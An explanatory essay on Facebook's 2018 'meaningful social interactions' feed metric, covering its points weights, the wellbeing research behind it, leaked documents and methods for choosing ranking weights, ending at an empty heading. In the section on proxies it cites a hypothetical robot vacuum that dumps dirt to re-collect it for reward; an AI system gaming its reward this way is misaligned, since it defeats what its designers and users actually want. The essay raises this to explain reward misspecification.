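# Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric as a stand-in for wellbeing, and what it teaches about specifying objectives

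## What Facebook changed in 2018 and how its feed ranks posts

In January 2018, Facebook introduced meaningful social interactions (MSI), a score that gives points for what users do with a post, such as commenting, resharing or reacting with an emoji. Some of these actions earn more points than others. Facebook used MSI to help order the posts in each user's feed, and made raising the score a company goal for its product teams. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for users' wellbeing. Company researchers later warned, in memos that became public in 2021, that the change was rewarding posts that made people angry with one another.

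The episode has drawn attention well beyond social media because the underlying situation is common. Facebook wanted to improve its users' wellbeing, which it could not count, so it chose a countable measure that seemed to go along with wellbeing and had software increase it across two billion users. AI developers do much the same when they train a system to earn a numerical reward, and much AI safety research examines what happens when increasing the reward does not achieve what the developers wanted.

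### How a ranked feed works

The News Feed, which Facebook renamed Feed in 2022, is the scrolling list of posts that users see when they open the site. In 2010, Facebook ordered the list with EdgeRank, a short formula written by engineers, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. EdgeRank combined an estimate of how much the user wanted to hear from the person posting with a weight for the type of post (photos counted for more than text), and lowered a post's priority as it aged. Facebook then replaced it with machine learning, which finds patterns in past data instead of following rules written by people.

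Facebook (2021) explained the newer method through an imaginary user, Juan. Since Juan last logged in, his friend Wei has posted a photo of a cocker spaniel and his friend Saanvi a video of her morning run. A Page he follows (the public account of a business, publisher or celebrity) has posted an article about viewing the Milky Way, and a cooking group has added four sourdough recipes. The average user has more than 1,000 such posts waiting every day, far more than anyone will read, so posts ranked near the bottom are unlikely to be seen.

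The software first gathers the candidates, which are the posts that Juan's friends, groups and Pages have shared with him since his last visit, plus older ones he never scrolled down to. A post he has already seen can come back if his friends have since started a conversation under it.

Next, a trained model estimates how likely Juan is to take various actions on each candidate post, such as liking it or commenting on it. It uses thousands of signals, including the type of post, its age and Juan's history with the author. If Juan often interacts with Saanvi and tends to prefer videos to photos, the model will give her running video a higher chance of a like than Wei's dog photo. Most of these predictions concern engagement, meaning any action a user takes on a post, but a few concern opinions. Meta, Facebook's parent company, lists more than 100 prediction models in its description of the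 feed, including one that estimates whether a user would call a post worth their time.

Juan now has a handful of probabilities for every post, and the software has to turn them into a single order. It multiplies each probability by a weight, which is the number of points that designers have assigned to that kind of action, and adds up the results:

V = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here p₁ is the chance that Juan likes a post, p₂ is the chance that he shares it, and w₁ and w₂ are the points for a like and a share. The post with the highest ranking score, V, generally goes to the top.

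Some invented numbers make the role of the weights plain. Suppose the model gives Saanvi's video a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a share, and gives the Milky Way article a 10% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a share. If a like and a share are each worth one point, the video scores 0.31 and the article 0.15, so the video goes first. If a share is worth ten points, the video scores 0.40 and the article 0.60, and the order flips. Juan's habits are the same in both cases, and so are the model's predictions. (Real probabilities are much smaller. On most platforms, Narayanan notes, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts that the software recommends.)

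The score combines probabilities, which the model learns from a huge record of past behaviour, with weights, which people choose. Facebook's engineers wrote in 2021 that they based the weights on surveys asking users which interactions they found meaningful, and that the weights could differ from one user to another.

Scoring every post in full would take too much computing power, so a lightweight model first cuts Juan's candidate posts to about 500. The main model then scores each of those. A final pass adds variety so that he doesn't get one video after another. Facebook also checks separately for harmful material, which it may move down the list whatever its score.

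This description dates from 2021, but the outline was already in place when the MSI change arrived. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed at the time, described the same sequence of available stories, signals, predictions and score in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (2018). Narayanan pieced together the MSI formula from Facebook's public statements and the leaked documents. It was a weighted sum of predicted interactions, adjusted for how close the user was to the person posting.

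### The January 2018 change

On 11 January 2018 Zuckerberg announced in a Facebook post that he was changing the goal he gave the company's product teams from helping people find "relevant content" to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", above all with friends and family. *Building a Better News Feed for You* (Mosseri, 2016) had similarly described the aim as showing people the stories "most relevant to them". Zuckerberg's stated reason for the change was wellbeing. NHPR's *Facebook Rolls Out New Plan For News Feed* (2018) quotes a passage in which he wrote that research linked using social media to connect with people we care about with feeling less lonely, and with long-term measures of happiness and health. Passively reading articles or watching videos, he added, "may not be as good". He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and presented this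 as an acceptable tradeoff.

Mosseri (2018) gave the practical details the same month in *Bringing People Closer Together*. He wrote that reactions, comments and shares already helped decide a post's position. The update added a prediction of which posts a user would want to interact with friends about, and it favored posts from friends and family over public ones, so publishers and businesses would reach fewer people. Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Ned Berke (2018), who took notes at a Facebook webinar for news publishers that February, recorded that an exchange between two people would now count for more than one between a person and a Page. Mosseri gave no point values, and he did not mention that engagement had fallen during 2017 or that staff had drawn up the MSI plan in December in response. Metz later reported that sequence from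 internal documents in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*.

### How the inside story became public

Most of what outsiders know about the points, the tests and the arguments over them comes from Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook. She photographed internal documents on her phone before she left, and in 2021 gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. New America's *Meta's Missteps* (2023) reports that there were about 20,000 screenshots. Haugen alleged that the company was putting profit ahead of safety and hiding its own research from investors and the public. The *Wall Street Journal* began a series based on the documents in September 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, an article in that series by Hagey and Horwitz, gave the first detailed inside account of MSI.

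Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October, while her lawyers were sending Congress copies of the filings with the names of users and junior employees blacked out. On 25 October a consortium of 17 American news organisations and a separate European group began publishing their own stories from the redacted copies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Just what are the 'Facebook Papers'?* (2021), the consortium's members agreed on a starting time and shared briefings, but each did its own reporting.

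The documents themselves came out more slowly. The technology site Gizmodo released them in batches from April 2022, after a panel of outside experts reviewed them. In October 2023, Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab opened a searchable archive of material going back to 2016. GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive* puts the Harvard collection at more than 800 documents, while *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, puts the whole cache at more than 1,300.

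Leaked memos are limited evidence because they are incomplete and can be out of date. Haugen could photograph only what she could reach, and editors then withheld some of it. Gizmodo, for example, published parts 2, 4 and 5 of an internal series explaining the MSI metric but withheld parts 1 and 3 as too sensitive. A memo from 2018 records what somebody believed at the time about a system that Facebook kept changing for years.

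Employees also disagreed with one another, and many of the screenshots show them arguing on Workplace, the company's internal discussion board. One example is a May 2018 slide deck titled "Is Ranking Good?", which Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. Its author answered "Probably", and granted that people use Facebook less wherever the company turns ranking off, but also argued that ranking devalues friendship. If the software hides dull posts anyway, adding a near-stranger as a friend has no downside, and people then share less that is personal. Colleagues disputed this in the comments, so a reader who saw only the slides could easily mistake them for the company's considered view. *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, in Platformer, reports a similar caution from a former member of Facebook's integrity staff (the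 teams that deal with harmful content), who thought outsiders would misread the leaks if they did not know the company's "posting culture".

Facebook's main defence was that the press quoted leaked documents selectively. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (September 2021), Nick Clegg, then the company's vice president of global affairs, denied that it ignored inconvenient research. He accused the newspaper of "cherry-picking selective quotes from individual pieces of leaked material" and pointed out that a company cannot act on every idea a researcher raises. A month later, Zuckerberg told investors that the press was trying to "selectively use leaked documents to paint a false picture of our company" (Vanian, 2021, *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple*).

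Clegg has a point about motives, which are hard to infer from a handful of memos. The press also had a stake in the story, since the 2018 change had cut many publishers' traffic. But both men objected to how journalists had selected and framed the documents, which is different from calling them fake. Several of the memos about MSI also report measured results, such as those from a survey or a test on randomly chosen users, which are much harder to dismiss as one employee's opinion.

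### Targets, proxies and how they come apart

A target is what a designer says they want, and a proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for it. For example, a restaurant owner wants diners to enjoy their meals, but enjoyment is hard to observe, so the owner tracks the restaurant's average star rating online. Facebook's target was users' social wellbeing, and its proxy was a weighted count of comments, reshares and reactions.

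Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people start optimizing the measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when a central bank tries to steer monetary policy by it. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is usually credited to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities. (Strathern's "target" is the proxy, the number people are told to hit.) Suppose a restaurant owner starts paying waiters a bonus for every five-star review, and the waiters give free desserts to anyone who will post one. The rating rises while the cooking stays the same, so the owner now knows less about the diners than before the bonus.

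Reward misspecification is the corresponding problem in AI. Many AI systems learn by trial and error, adjusting their actions to get more of a numerical reward. If the reward differs from what the designers want, a system can earn a high reward at the expense of the goal. A well-known textbook example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for each gram of dirt it picks up. Its best policy is to repeatedly tip the dirt back onto the carpet and pick it up again. The robot can learn this without malice or misunderstanding, because the reward favours it.

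MSI looks like a similar case, since Facebook heavily optimized a proxy that software could count in place of a target that nobody could. One reason to hesitate is that Facebook earned its money from people's engagement, so raising the proxy suited the company whether or not users were better off. Another is that Facebook's staff wrote the scoring formula themselves, whereas much of the worry in AI concerns goals that a system might acquire in training without anyone writing them down. Was this the same failure that AI researchers worry about, and what should someone who writes objectives learn from it?

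## Choosing a stand-in: from wellbeing to comments and reshares

Facebook could not measure wellbeing, so it scored comments and reshares instead. It reasoned that people who use social media actively, by writing to others, fare better than people who scroll and read, and that contact with close friends is the most beneficial kind of active use. It treated comments, reshares and reactions as a fair measure of such contact, so a feed that produced more of them should leave users better off. Academics had studied the early steps in this reasoning for years, but the last step rested mainly on research that Facebook did itself in late 2017, while it was building the metric in little over a month.

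### Active and passive use

A month before the MSI announcement, Facebook published its reading of the research on its corporate blog. David Ginsberg, who directed research for the Facebook app, and Moira Burke, a social psychologist on the company's research staff, argued in *Hard Questions* (2017) that the effect of social media depends on how people use it. They wrote that people who spend a lot of time reading without interacting report feeling worse afterwards, perhaps because others post flattering versions of their lives, which invite comparison. People who exchange messages and comments with close friends tend to report feeling better.

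The best evidence that passive reading does harm came from an experiment on University of Michigan students. Verduyn and colleagues (2015), in *Passive Facebook usage undermines affective well-being*, randomly assigned some students to read Facebook for ten minutes and others to post or talk to friends on it. By the end of the day the readers were in a worse mood. Because the assignment was random, the gap cannot come from unhappy people preferring to scroll. The researchers then prompted people during their daily lives to report what they had been doing and how they felt. Passive use again came before a drop in mood, and envy seemed to be the reason. Mood is only part of what Zuckerberg's announcement meant by wellbeing, though.

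Two years later, *Do Social Network Sites Enhance or Undermine Subjective Well-Being?* (Verduyn, Ybarra and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the wider literature and found the same pattern, but the link between passive use and lower wellbeing was more robust than the link between active use and higher wellbeing. A company that followed this evidence would have worked first on reducing passive scrolling. MSI instead gave points for activity and took none away for time spent reading.

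Two of the other studies in Ginsberg and Burke's post don't fit well with the division into active and passive use. Researchers from UC San Diego and Yale found worse mental health among people who liked twice as many posts as average, or who clicked on about four times as many links. Ginsberg and Burke listed this among the harms of passive use, yet liking a post is an action, and MSI gives points for it. At Cornell, stressed students who spent five minutes scrolling through their own Facebook profiles gained in self-affirmation (a sense of their own worth) compared with students who looked at a stranger's profile. Scrolling is about as passive as Facebook use gets, so what the students looked at seems to have mattered more than whether they interacted with it.

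### Close friends and acquaintances

Robert Kraut, a professor of human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, had been asking since the 1990s whether the internet makes people lonely. *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being* (Kraut and Burke, 2015) reviews that work. In 1997 Kraut's group gave computers and internet access to families with teenagers, and found that the more people went online, the more depressed they became over the following year. Few of the participants' close friends were online at the time. The group repeated the study from late 2000 with 922 Americans. This time, depression rose among those who went online to meet new people and spend time in groups of strangers, and fell among those who went online to talk to friends and family.

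In the study closest to MSI, *The Relationship between Facebook Use and Well-Being depends on Communication Type*, Burke and Kraut (2016) recruited 1,910 Facebook users in 91 countries through ads on the site. Participants answered a survey about their wellbeing once a month for three months. They also let the researchers match their answers to counts of what they had done on Facebook in the month before, according to Spice's (2016) article for Carnegie Mellon, *Friends Help Friends on Facebook Feel Better*. The researchers used these counts because people remember their own activity poorly.

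Activity logs show who wrote to whom, but not how close they are. In the version of the study that Kraut and Burke describe, 1,927 users rated how close they felt to up to eight of their Facebook friends on a seven-point scale. The researchers trained a statistical model on the ratings and used it to estimate closeness for everyone else on the friend lists, about 130 people each. They counted friends who scored 5 or more as close.

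In *Online or offline*, Burke and Kraut (2016) reported that people who received about 50 more comments than average from close friends improved by 1–3% on life satisfaction, positive mood, social support and loneliness. Extra comments from acquaintances were associated with improvements about half that size, and reading about acquaintances without talking to them was associated with about 1% more negative mood. Spice reported that one-click feedback such as likes made no difference, and that receiving 60 comments from close friends in a month was associated with gains as large as those from getting married or having a baby.

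Burke and Kraut called the same effects "pretty small". The two descriptions are compatible, because survey scores of wellbeing barely change from month to month and even a wedding shifts them only a little. Sixty extra comments a month is also two more every day, all from close friends. The published accounts differ on which outcomes changed. Kraut and Burke also reported improvements in depression and stress, but Burke and Kraut reported no change in either.

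This design is better than a one-off survey because it compares people's answers with their own earlier ones, and the researchers found no sign that happier people went on to receive more comments. It still cannot establish cause. Suppose Saanvi, whose running video Juan saw, finishes her first marathon. Her friends leave many comments on her post about it and she reports a happy month, but the race, rather than the comments, may have cheered her up. Kraut and Burke adjusted for major events such as a death in the family, but conceded that some other life change could still have produced the pattern.

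The clearest gains also went to the person who received the comments. Ginsberg and Burke wrote of people who "sent or received" more messages, but Kraut and Burke's detailed findings are about receiving. The ranking software chooses what Juan sees partly by how likely he is to comment on it. If he comments on Saanvi's video, this research gives us much more reason to expect a gain for Saanvi than for Juan.

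Most important for what followed, the researchers counted the comments without reading them. This protected participants' privacy, but it meant that a condolence and an insult each entered the data as one comment. Burke told Spice that friends' messages "may be uplifting", and that the mere act of writing reminds the recipient of a relationship. The counts could not separate these two effects. Ignoring the text probably mattered little in 2016, because the comments that close friends write unprompted are presumably mostly kind. But Burke and Kraut collected their data before Facebook made interactions a company-wide goal, and a feed that favors posts because they draw comments may draw comments of a different kind.

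Facebook also assumed that people use the site to keep up with friends. Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who studies media and social change, told Metz that people in Myanmar use it more as a news service. Where people use it that way, the findings about close friends apply to only a small part of what happens on the site.

### What a count of comments leaves out

To work out which buttons reflected friendship, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of its largest countries about "what feedback they find meaningful to give and to receive". According to an internal note from December 2017 that Metz describes, respondents found more meaning in whom they interacted with than in the type of interaction. Many also placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the person resharing and that person's friends.

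Respondents cared more about who an interaction was with than what type it was, which agrees with Burke and Kraut's findings. Facebook acted on this by adjusting the points for how close the two people were. But the preference also counts against the basic design, because the score starts from the type of interaction and treats the relationship as a correction. The answers about resharing fit the design even less well. If Juan reshares Wei's photo to his own friends, Wei may get nothing social out of it, but Facebook still counted reshares. Its data scientists combined the survey answers with experiments on users' behaviour to set the points for each interaction.

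A sample of 69,000 gives precise answers, but only to the questions asked. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note does not mention asking users about the content of actual posts or the comments people might leave on them. Someone asked in general whether comments are meaningful will probably think of a friend's comment under a holiday photo. They are less likely to think of a cousin's fourth reply in an argument about immigration, though that is also a comment from someone they know.

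The note tried to separate substantial comments from trivial ones. It counted a comment as "significant" if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Length seemed relevant because Kraut and Burke had found that written comments did more good than likes, and a longer comment takes more effort. But anger can also make people write at length, and "So sorry to hear about your dad" and "You have no idea what you're talking about" both pass the test.

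Reactions have the same problem. In December 2019 a Facebook employee wrote that people in Myanmar take a "haha" reaction on a serious post as an insult. Metz reports that all reactions still carried equal weight at the time, so a mocking "haha" earned as many points as an affectionate reaction.

People may also not regard this sort of activity as social contact at all. *When is social media use social interaction?* (Hall, 2018) reports three studies in which people rarely counted their social media use as social interaction. When they did, it was usually a one-on-one conversation with someone close to them. Much of what Facebook ranks is posts to a wide audience, with public comments.

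On the earnings call for the last quarter of 2017, Zuckerberg had given investors a definition closer to wellbeing. He said that Facebook would measure the interactions that people "report to us as meaningful", and described a panel of thousands of users whom the company asked for the most meaningful content they had seen. Jonathan Stray quotes the call in *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, an essay for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose funders include Facebook. He calls the link between meaningful interactions and wellbeing "theoretical", because Facebook had deduced it from earlier research on active and passive use. Asking a panel for the most meaningful content they saw yields good examples, some of which will have many comments, but it does not show how many other posts with just as many comments left people feeling worse.

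Burke and Kraut later helped to study meaningful interactions directly. In *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape?* (Litt, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan described a recent social interaction in their own words. The meaningful ones had an emotional, informational or practical impact. A count of comments records that an exchange took place but doesn't measure its impact on the people involved.

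### How the premise held up

Researchers kept testing the claim about active and passive use after 2018, and the results mostly did not support it. Of three meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) published in 2019, one linked active use to higher wellbeing, and the other two contradicted that finding.

*The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being* (Valkenburg, van Driel and Beyens, 2022) reviewed 40 survey-based studies published from 2017 onwards. Thirty-six of them had their own way of measuring active or passive use. The reviewers sorted the reported associations by size and counted one as support only if it ran in the predicted direction and was more than very small. For most studies, that meant a correlation of at least 0.10, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one.

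| Claim | Support in measures of wellbeing (such as happiness) | Support in measures of ill-being (such as depression) |
|---|---|---|
| Active use helps | 22 of 56 associations | 0 of 36 |
| Passive use harms | 7 of 46 | 15 of 34 |

A tally like this weights small and large studies equally, and 27 of the 40 studies surveyed people only once. Still, none of the 36 associations between active use and ill-being linked more active use to less ill-being, as Facebook's reasoning required.

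The review also found that studies categorised the same behaviours differently. Three classed likes or comments as active use, and three classed them as passive. When researchers used a statistical procedure to group the behaviours, likes and comments fitted about equally well in both groups. Facebook chose these same actions as its count of active use. Valkenburg and colleagues explain that active use is supposed to help by bringing in replies and support, but a person takes in that support by reading it, which is passive. They also note that all 40 studies measured the time people spent, not the content they saw or wrote.

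Godard and Holtzman (2024), in *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health*, pooled far more evidence, with 897 effect sizes from 141 studies and about 145,000 participants. Most correlations were below 0.10. People who used social media more actively reported somewhat higher wellbeing, with a correlation of 0.15, so active use accounts for about 2% of the variation in wellbeing. They also reported more symptoms of anxiety (0.12). The largest correlation, 0.34, was between active use and feeling supported online.

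These reviews cast less doubt on Burke and Kraut's narrower finding than on the broad one. Burke's early work treated receiving comments and likes as a separate category. According to *Observed Instagram use and satisfaction with life*, later researchers merged sending and posting into "active use" and dropped receiving, so much of the later evidence is not about comments received from close friends. The closest comparison in Valkenburg and colleagues' review is private messaging, where only one of ten associations supported the claim, but that is a small number of associations, and those studies, like the others, measured time spent.

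The newest evidence points to measuring how connected people feel, rather than how active they are. For Godard's *A meta-analysis and intensive longitudinal investigation*, a 2025 doctoral thesis, 495 young adults answered 21 short surveys over seven days about their social media use, their mood, and how connected they felt to others online. Active use went with feeling more connected, and passive use with feeling less so. People who felt more connected were in a better mood, both at the time and later. The strength of these links all varied from person to person. If the benefit comes from feeling connected, a long argument in a comment thread that leaves both sides feeling further apart is active use without that benefit.

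### Construct validity

The weakness in Facebook's reasoning is what psychologists call poor construct validity. A construct is a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or quality of life, and a measure has construct validity if it captures the construct it is named after. An "intelligence" test made up entirely of difficult words would have poor construct validity because it would mostly measure vocabulary, even if its scores were consistent and predicted school grades.

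Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, applied this idea to recommendation systems. They start from the observation that people engage with things they do not value: someone may reply to a post because it made them angry. So they treat value as a hidden yes-or-no variable, V, and make the objective

P(V = 1 | behaviours)

which is the probability that a user values an item, given everything the user did with it. A comment then matters only as far as it is evidence of value.

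To learn this probability from data, they need one behaviour whose meaning they already know, which they call an anchor. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button, assuming that a user who clicks it almost certainly does not value the tweet. They also diagrammed which behaviours depend on others (a user has to click on a tweet before replying to it, for example). They then compared tweets that Twitter had recommended at random with tweets that its algorithm had picked, assuming that the algorithm's picks were more valuable on average. The model used this information to estimate how strongly every other behaviour indicates that a user values a tweet. Retweets were stronger evidence than replies, which were stronger evidence than clicks.

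The method also lets one behaviour change the meaning of another. Imagine that users comment on 30 posts, of which they value 20, and that they hide 6 of the 10 they do not value and none of the others. If we know only that a user commented, there is a 67% chance that they valued the post. The chance falls to zero if they also hid the post and rises to 83% (20 out of 24) if they did not. A weighted sum like MSI adds the same points for the comment in every case.

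This approach has weaknesses. It assumes that the algorithm's picks are more valuable, which Milli and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful if the algorithm was built to win clicks. The choice of anchor also determines what "value" means. A button for rejecting tweets shows what people dislike, but someone can enjoy every post in the feed and still end the year lonelier. The method's strength is that it makes designers state the concept they want to measure and say which evidence connects it to the data.

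By that standard, MSI needs support for two separate claims: that the score measures meaningful social interaction, and that meaningful social interaction improves wellbeing. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that "a significant amount of internal and external research" had gone into the metric. Most of the external research concerns the second claim, which has modest support when close friends are involved. The first claim has much less support. The score counts interactions, and its adjustment for closeness captures some of what makes them social. Apart from comment length, almost nothing in the score indicates whether an exchange was meaningful.

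A designer can check for this before assigning any weights by taking cases that would score well and finding out whether the target is present in them. For MSI, the designer could draw perhaps 2,000 comment exchanges between friends at random and ask both people, a day later, whether the exchange had left them feeling closer. Half of the sample should come from posts with unusually many comments, because the new ranking would show those posts to more people. Suppose 90% of exchanges under ordinary posts pass, but only 40% of those under the busiest posts. The comment count would then be a poor stand-in on the posts that the ranking would promote most. Changing the points for a comment would not help, since good and bad exchanges would still earn the same number. The designer would need another signal to tell them apart, such as the tone of the comments or the survey answers.

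## Setting the weights: the points formula, worked through

Facebook staff fixed the points for MSI in an internal note dated 21 December 2017, three weeks before Zuckerberg announced the change. Metz describes them as the final weights for the first half of 2018. The two main press accounts agree on all but one:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
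| RSVP to an event | 15 (Metz) or 30 (Hagey and Horwitz) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A message or reshare counted as significant if it passed the same five-token test as a comment or included a photo or video. Juan's reshare of the Milky Way article is worth 5 points if he adds nothing, and 30 if he types "You all need to see this" above it. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a newsletter's summary of leaked documents, lists comments at 15 to 30 points depending on length, so a comment too short to be significant may still have been worth as much as three reactions.

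Hagey and Horwitz also list a "reply to an invite" at five points. Metz does not mention this item, so the reporters may have worked from different versions of the scale. The difference matters little for ordinary posts, which contain no invitation.

Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. Members of the same group got a multiplier of 0.5, and strangers got 0.3. Neither account gives a figure for friends, but it was presumably 1, so that interactions between friends counted in full.

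On that assumption, the scale gives closeness less influence than Facebook's survey suggested it should have. The type of interaction can change the points by a factor of 30, and closeness by little more than three. For example, a five-word comment from a stranger earns 9 points, while a heart emoji from a friend earns 5.

### From points to a ranking score

Facebook could use this scale to count interactions that had already happened, which gives a total for the whole site. It could also apply the scale to predictions, which gives each post a score before the user sees it. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute reconstructs the ranking score in this second sense:

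score = c × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ)

The part in brackets is the weighted sum that ordered Juan's feed earlier, with the MSI points as the weights. The new term, c, is the closeness multiplier for the user and the person who posted.

Unlike EdgeRank, MSI had no hand-set weights for types of post, because the model could learn from Juan's history that he prefers videos.

By the same logic, Narayanan points out, the formula should not need c either, because the model should also discover whether Juan prefers posts from friends. He argues that engineers included c to work against the predictions, hoping to make Juan more satisfied in the long run, which the model cannot measure. The term pushes posts from friends and family up the feed even when he is more likely to interact with something else.

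An invented example shows how far the multiplier can do that job. Suppose that Juan has two posts waiting, a friend's family photo and a quarrelsome post about immigration. The model estimates how likely he is to react to each:

| Interaction | Points | Photo: probability | Photo: score | Quarrel: probability | Quarrel: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reaction | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
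| Significant comment | 30 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 1.80 |
| Significant reshare | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Total before multiplier | | | 1.15 | | 2.55 |

Juan is six times as likely to like the photo as the quarrel, but that gives the photo only a quarter of a point more. He is four percentage points more likely to comment on the quarrel, and at 30 points a comment, that difference gives the quarrel 1.2 points, more than the photo's entire score.

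The order of the two posts now depends on who posted the quarrel:

- If a friend posted it, it keeps its full 2.55 points and goes well above the photo.
- If a fellow group member posted it, it scores 1.275 and still goes above the photo, though narrowly.
- If a stranger posted it, it scores 0.765 and the photo goes first.

The photo ranks above the quarrel only if it comes from a friend and the quarrel's multiplier is below about 0.45, which is 1.15 divided by 2.55. If a fellow group member had posted the photo, it would score 0.575 and rank below even the stranger's quarrel. If Juan's friend Wei reshares a stranger's quarrelsome post, and the software treats Wei as the person posting, the multiplier goes back up to 1 and the quarrel would outrank the photo.

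Changing the weights would help in some of these cases. If a significant comment or reshare earned 15 points instead of 30, the photo would score 0.85 and rank above the group member's quarrel, at 0.75. The friend's quarrel would still rank first, at 1.50. When both posts come from friends, the multiplier is the same and doesn't affect their order, and the quarrel ranks above the photo at any weight above 2 points.

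Facebook's real scores included terms that this formula leaves out. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, the average post scored a few hundred points, and some scored a billion or more. Even if Juan were certain to perform every action in the points table once, the formula would give only about 130. One of the missing terms was "downstream MSI", which Hagey and Horwitz describe as a boost for posts that people were likely to share or comment on as the posts passed down a chain of reshares. Unlike the formula above, downstream MSI also counted what other people might do after Juan.

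*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of academics and staff from seven platforms. It reports that the core of a ranking system is typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions, and that the full version often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments. The example therefore shows which way the weights pushed, but not where any real post appeared.

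### How Facebook found the numbers

The News Feed team decided in November 2017 to make meaningful interactions its goal, and wanted the metric ready by the end of the year. The December note, which Metz quotes, described the task as using "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment "in a little over one month". Besides the survey of 69,000 people, the team relied on experiments on feedback.

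In these experiments, Facebook arranged for some posts to get slightly more likes and others to get slightly more comments. Analysts used the results to predict how many additional original posts people would write, given the likes, comments and reactions on their earlier posts. They used those predictions to help build the scale.

Metz does not report the equation, but here is an example, with invented numbers, of how a prediction of this kind can become a weight. Suppose 1,000 extra likes lead people to write 2 more posts, and 1,000 extra comments lead them to write 60 more. Each comment then leads to as many new posts as 30 likes, so an analyst who sets a like at 1 point would set a comment at 30.

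Facebook badly wanted more posts. Hagey and Horwitz report that "original broadcast" posts, such as the paragraph and photo someone might post when their dog dies, had been declining for years despite everything the company tried. A weight based on these experiments measures how well each kind of feedback keeps people posting. The scale therefore tracked the supply of posts at least as much as how meaningful the interactions were.

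The method has some merit. People who feel ignored probably stop posting, so someone who posts again may have found the feedback rewarding. The experiments also changed the feedback people received, and Burke and Kraut found the clearest gains in wellbeing from receiving comments. Because Facebook changed the feedback itself, the results are better evidence of cause than a correlation between comments and posting would be.

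The problem is the outcome the analysts chose to measure. Someone whose post about immigration draws 40 angry replies may write another post to answer them, and the analysts would have counted that as a success for comments. Facebook could have asked the same people a few weeks later whether they felt less lonely or closer to their friends, and based the points on their answers. That would have taken longer than a month, because wellbeing scores change slowly and detecting the effect of a small change in feedback takes a very large sample.

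The experiments also tested only "a little more" feedback than usual. They are a reasonable guide to what one extra comment does under an ordinary post, but the formula gives each comment the same points no matter how many the post already has. Wei is probably much more pleased by the first comment on his dog photo than by the fiftieth.

The MSI scale counts an emoji reaction as worth five likes, a ratio that predates the new work. According to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), Facebook's ranking software had used it since 2017, on the theory that posts with many reactions were associated with more engagement. The December analysis may have confirmed the ratio independently, but staff first chose it to increase engagement, and it later became part of a measure of meaning.

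The order of the scale doesn't settle what it measures either, because a company that wanted only to keep its users, and had no interest in their wellbeing, could have chosen nearly the same order. The workshop participants in Cunningham and colleagues listed the kinds of engagement they thought best predicted whether users would keep coming back. They put long comments above short ones, reposts with text above reposts without, and reactions above likes, and they saw registering for an event as a sign of strong interest. MSI follows almost the same order.

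### What a principled weight would need

Rough methods like Facebook's are common. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, note that TikTok and Twitter also rank by weighted sums, and that employees usually choose the weights using a mix of user surveys, experiments and judgement. They found few guidelines for choosing weights, although the weights can greatly affect what people post. Companies keep using simple sums partly because designers can see what each weight does and change it.

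Milli, Pierson and Garg derived a rule for the case where two posts compete for one user's attention and the designer wants the more valuable one to go first. Two properties of each action matter. One is value-faithfulness, meaning how much more likely the user is to take the action on the post they value more. The other is variance, meaning how much the model's prediction would change if engineers trained it on different data. The best weight is proportional to the first divided by the second:

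weight ∝ value-faithfulness ÷ variance

Suppose Juan is 10 percentage points more likely to like a post he values than one he doesn't, and the variance of the like prediction is 0.01. Dividing the gap by the variance gives 0.10 ÷ 0.01 = 10. For comments, suppose the gap is 2 percentage points and the variance is 0.001, which gives 0.02 ÷ 0.001 = 20. A comment should then count for twice as much as a like. If Juan comments just as often on posts he doesn't value, the gap is zero and the weight should be zero too, however many new posts those comments inspire.

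The researchers also used their approach to choose weights for about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. The resulting weights gave users more value than weights that ignored variance. They also reduced misinformation and favored better-quality websites, although the rule is not designed to do either.

To apply this rule, a designer first has to know which posts people value. The researchers define value as what a user would think on reflection, so measuring it means asking people. Facebook was already asking users about their feeds. Zhang and Chen (2016), in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*, described a Feed Quality Panel of more than a thousand people who rated their feeds every day, and said that the company surveyed tens of thousands of others.

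### The survey panel as "ground truth"

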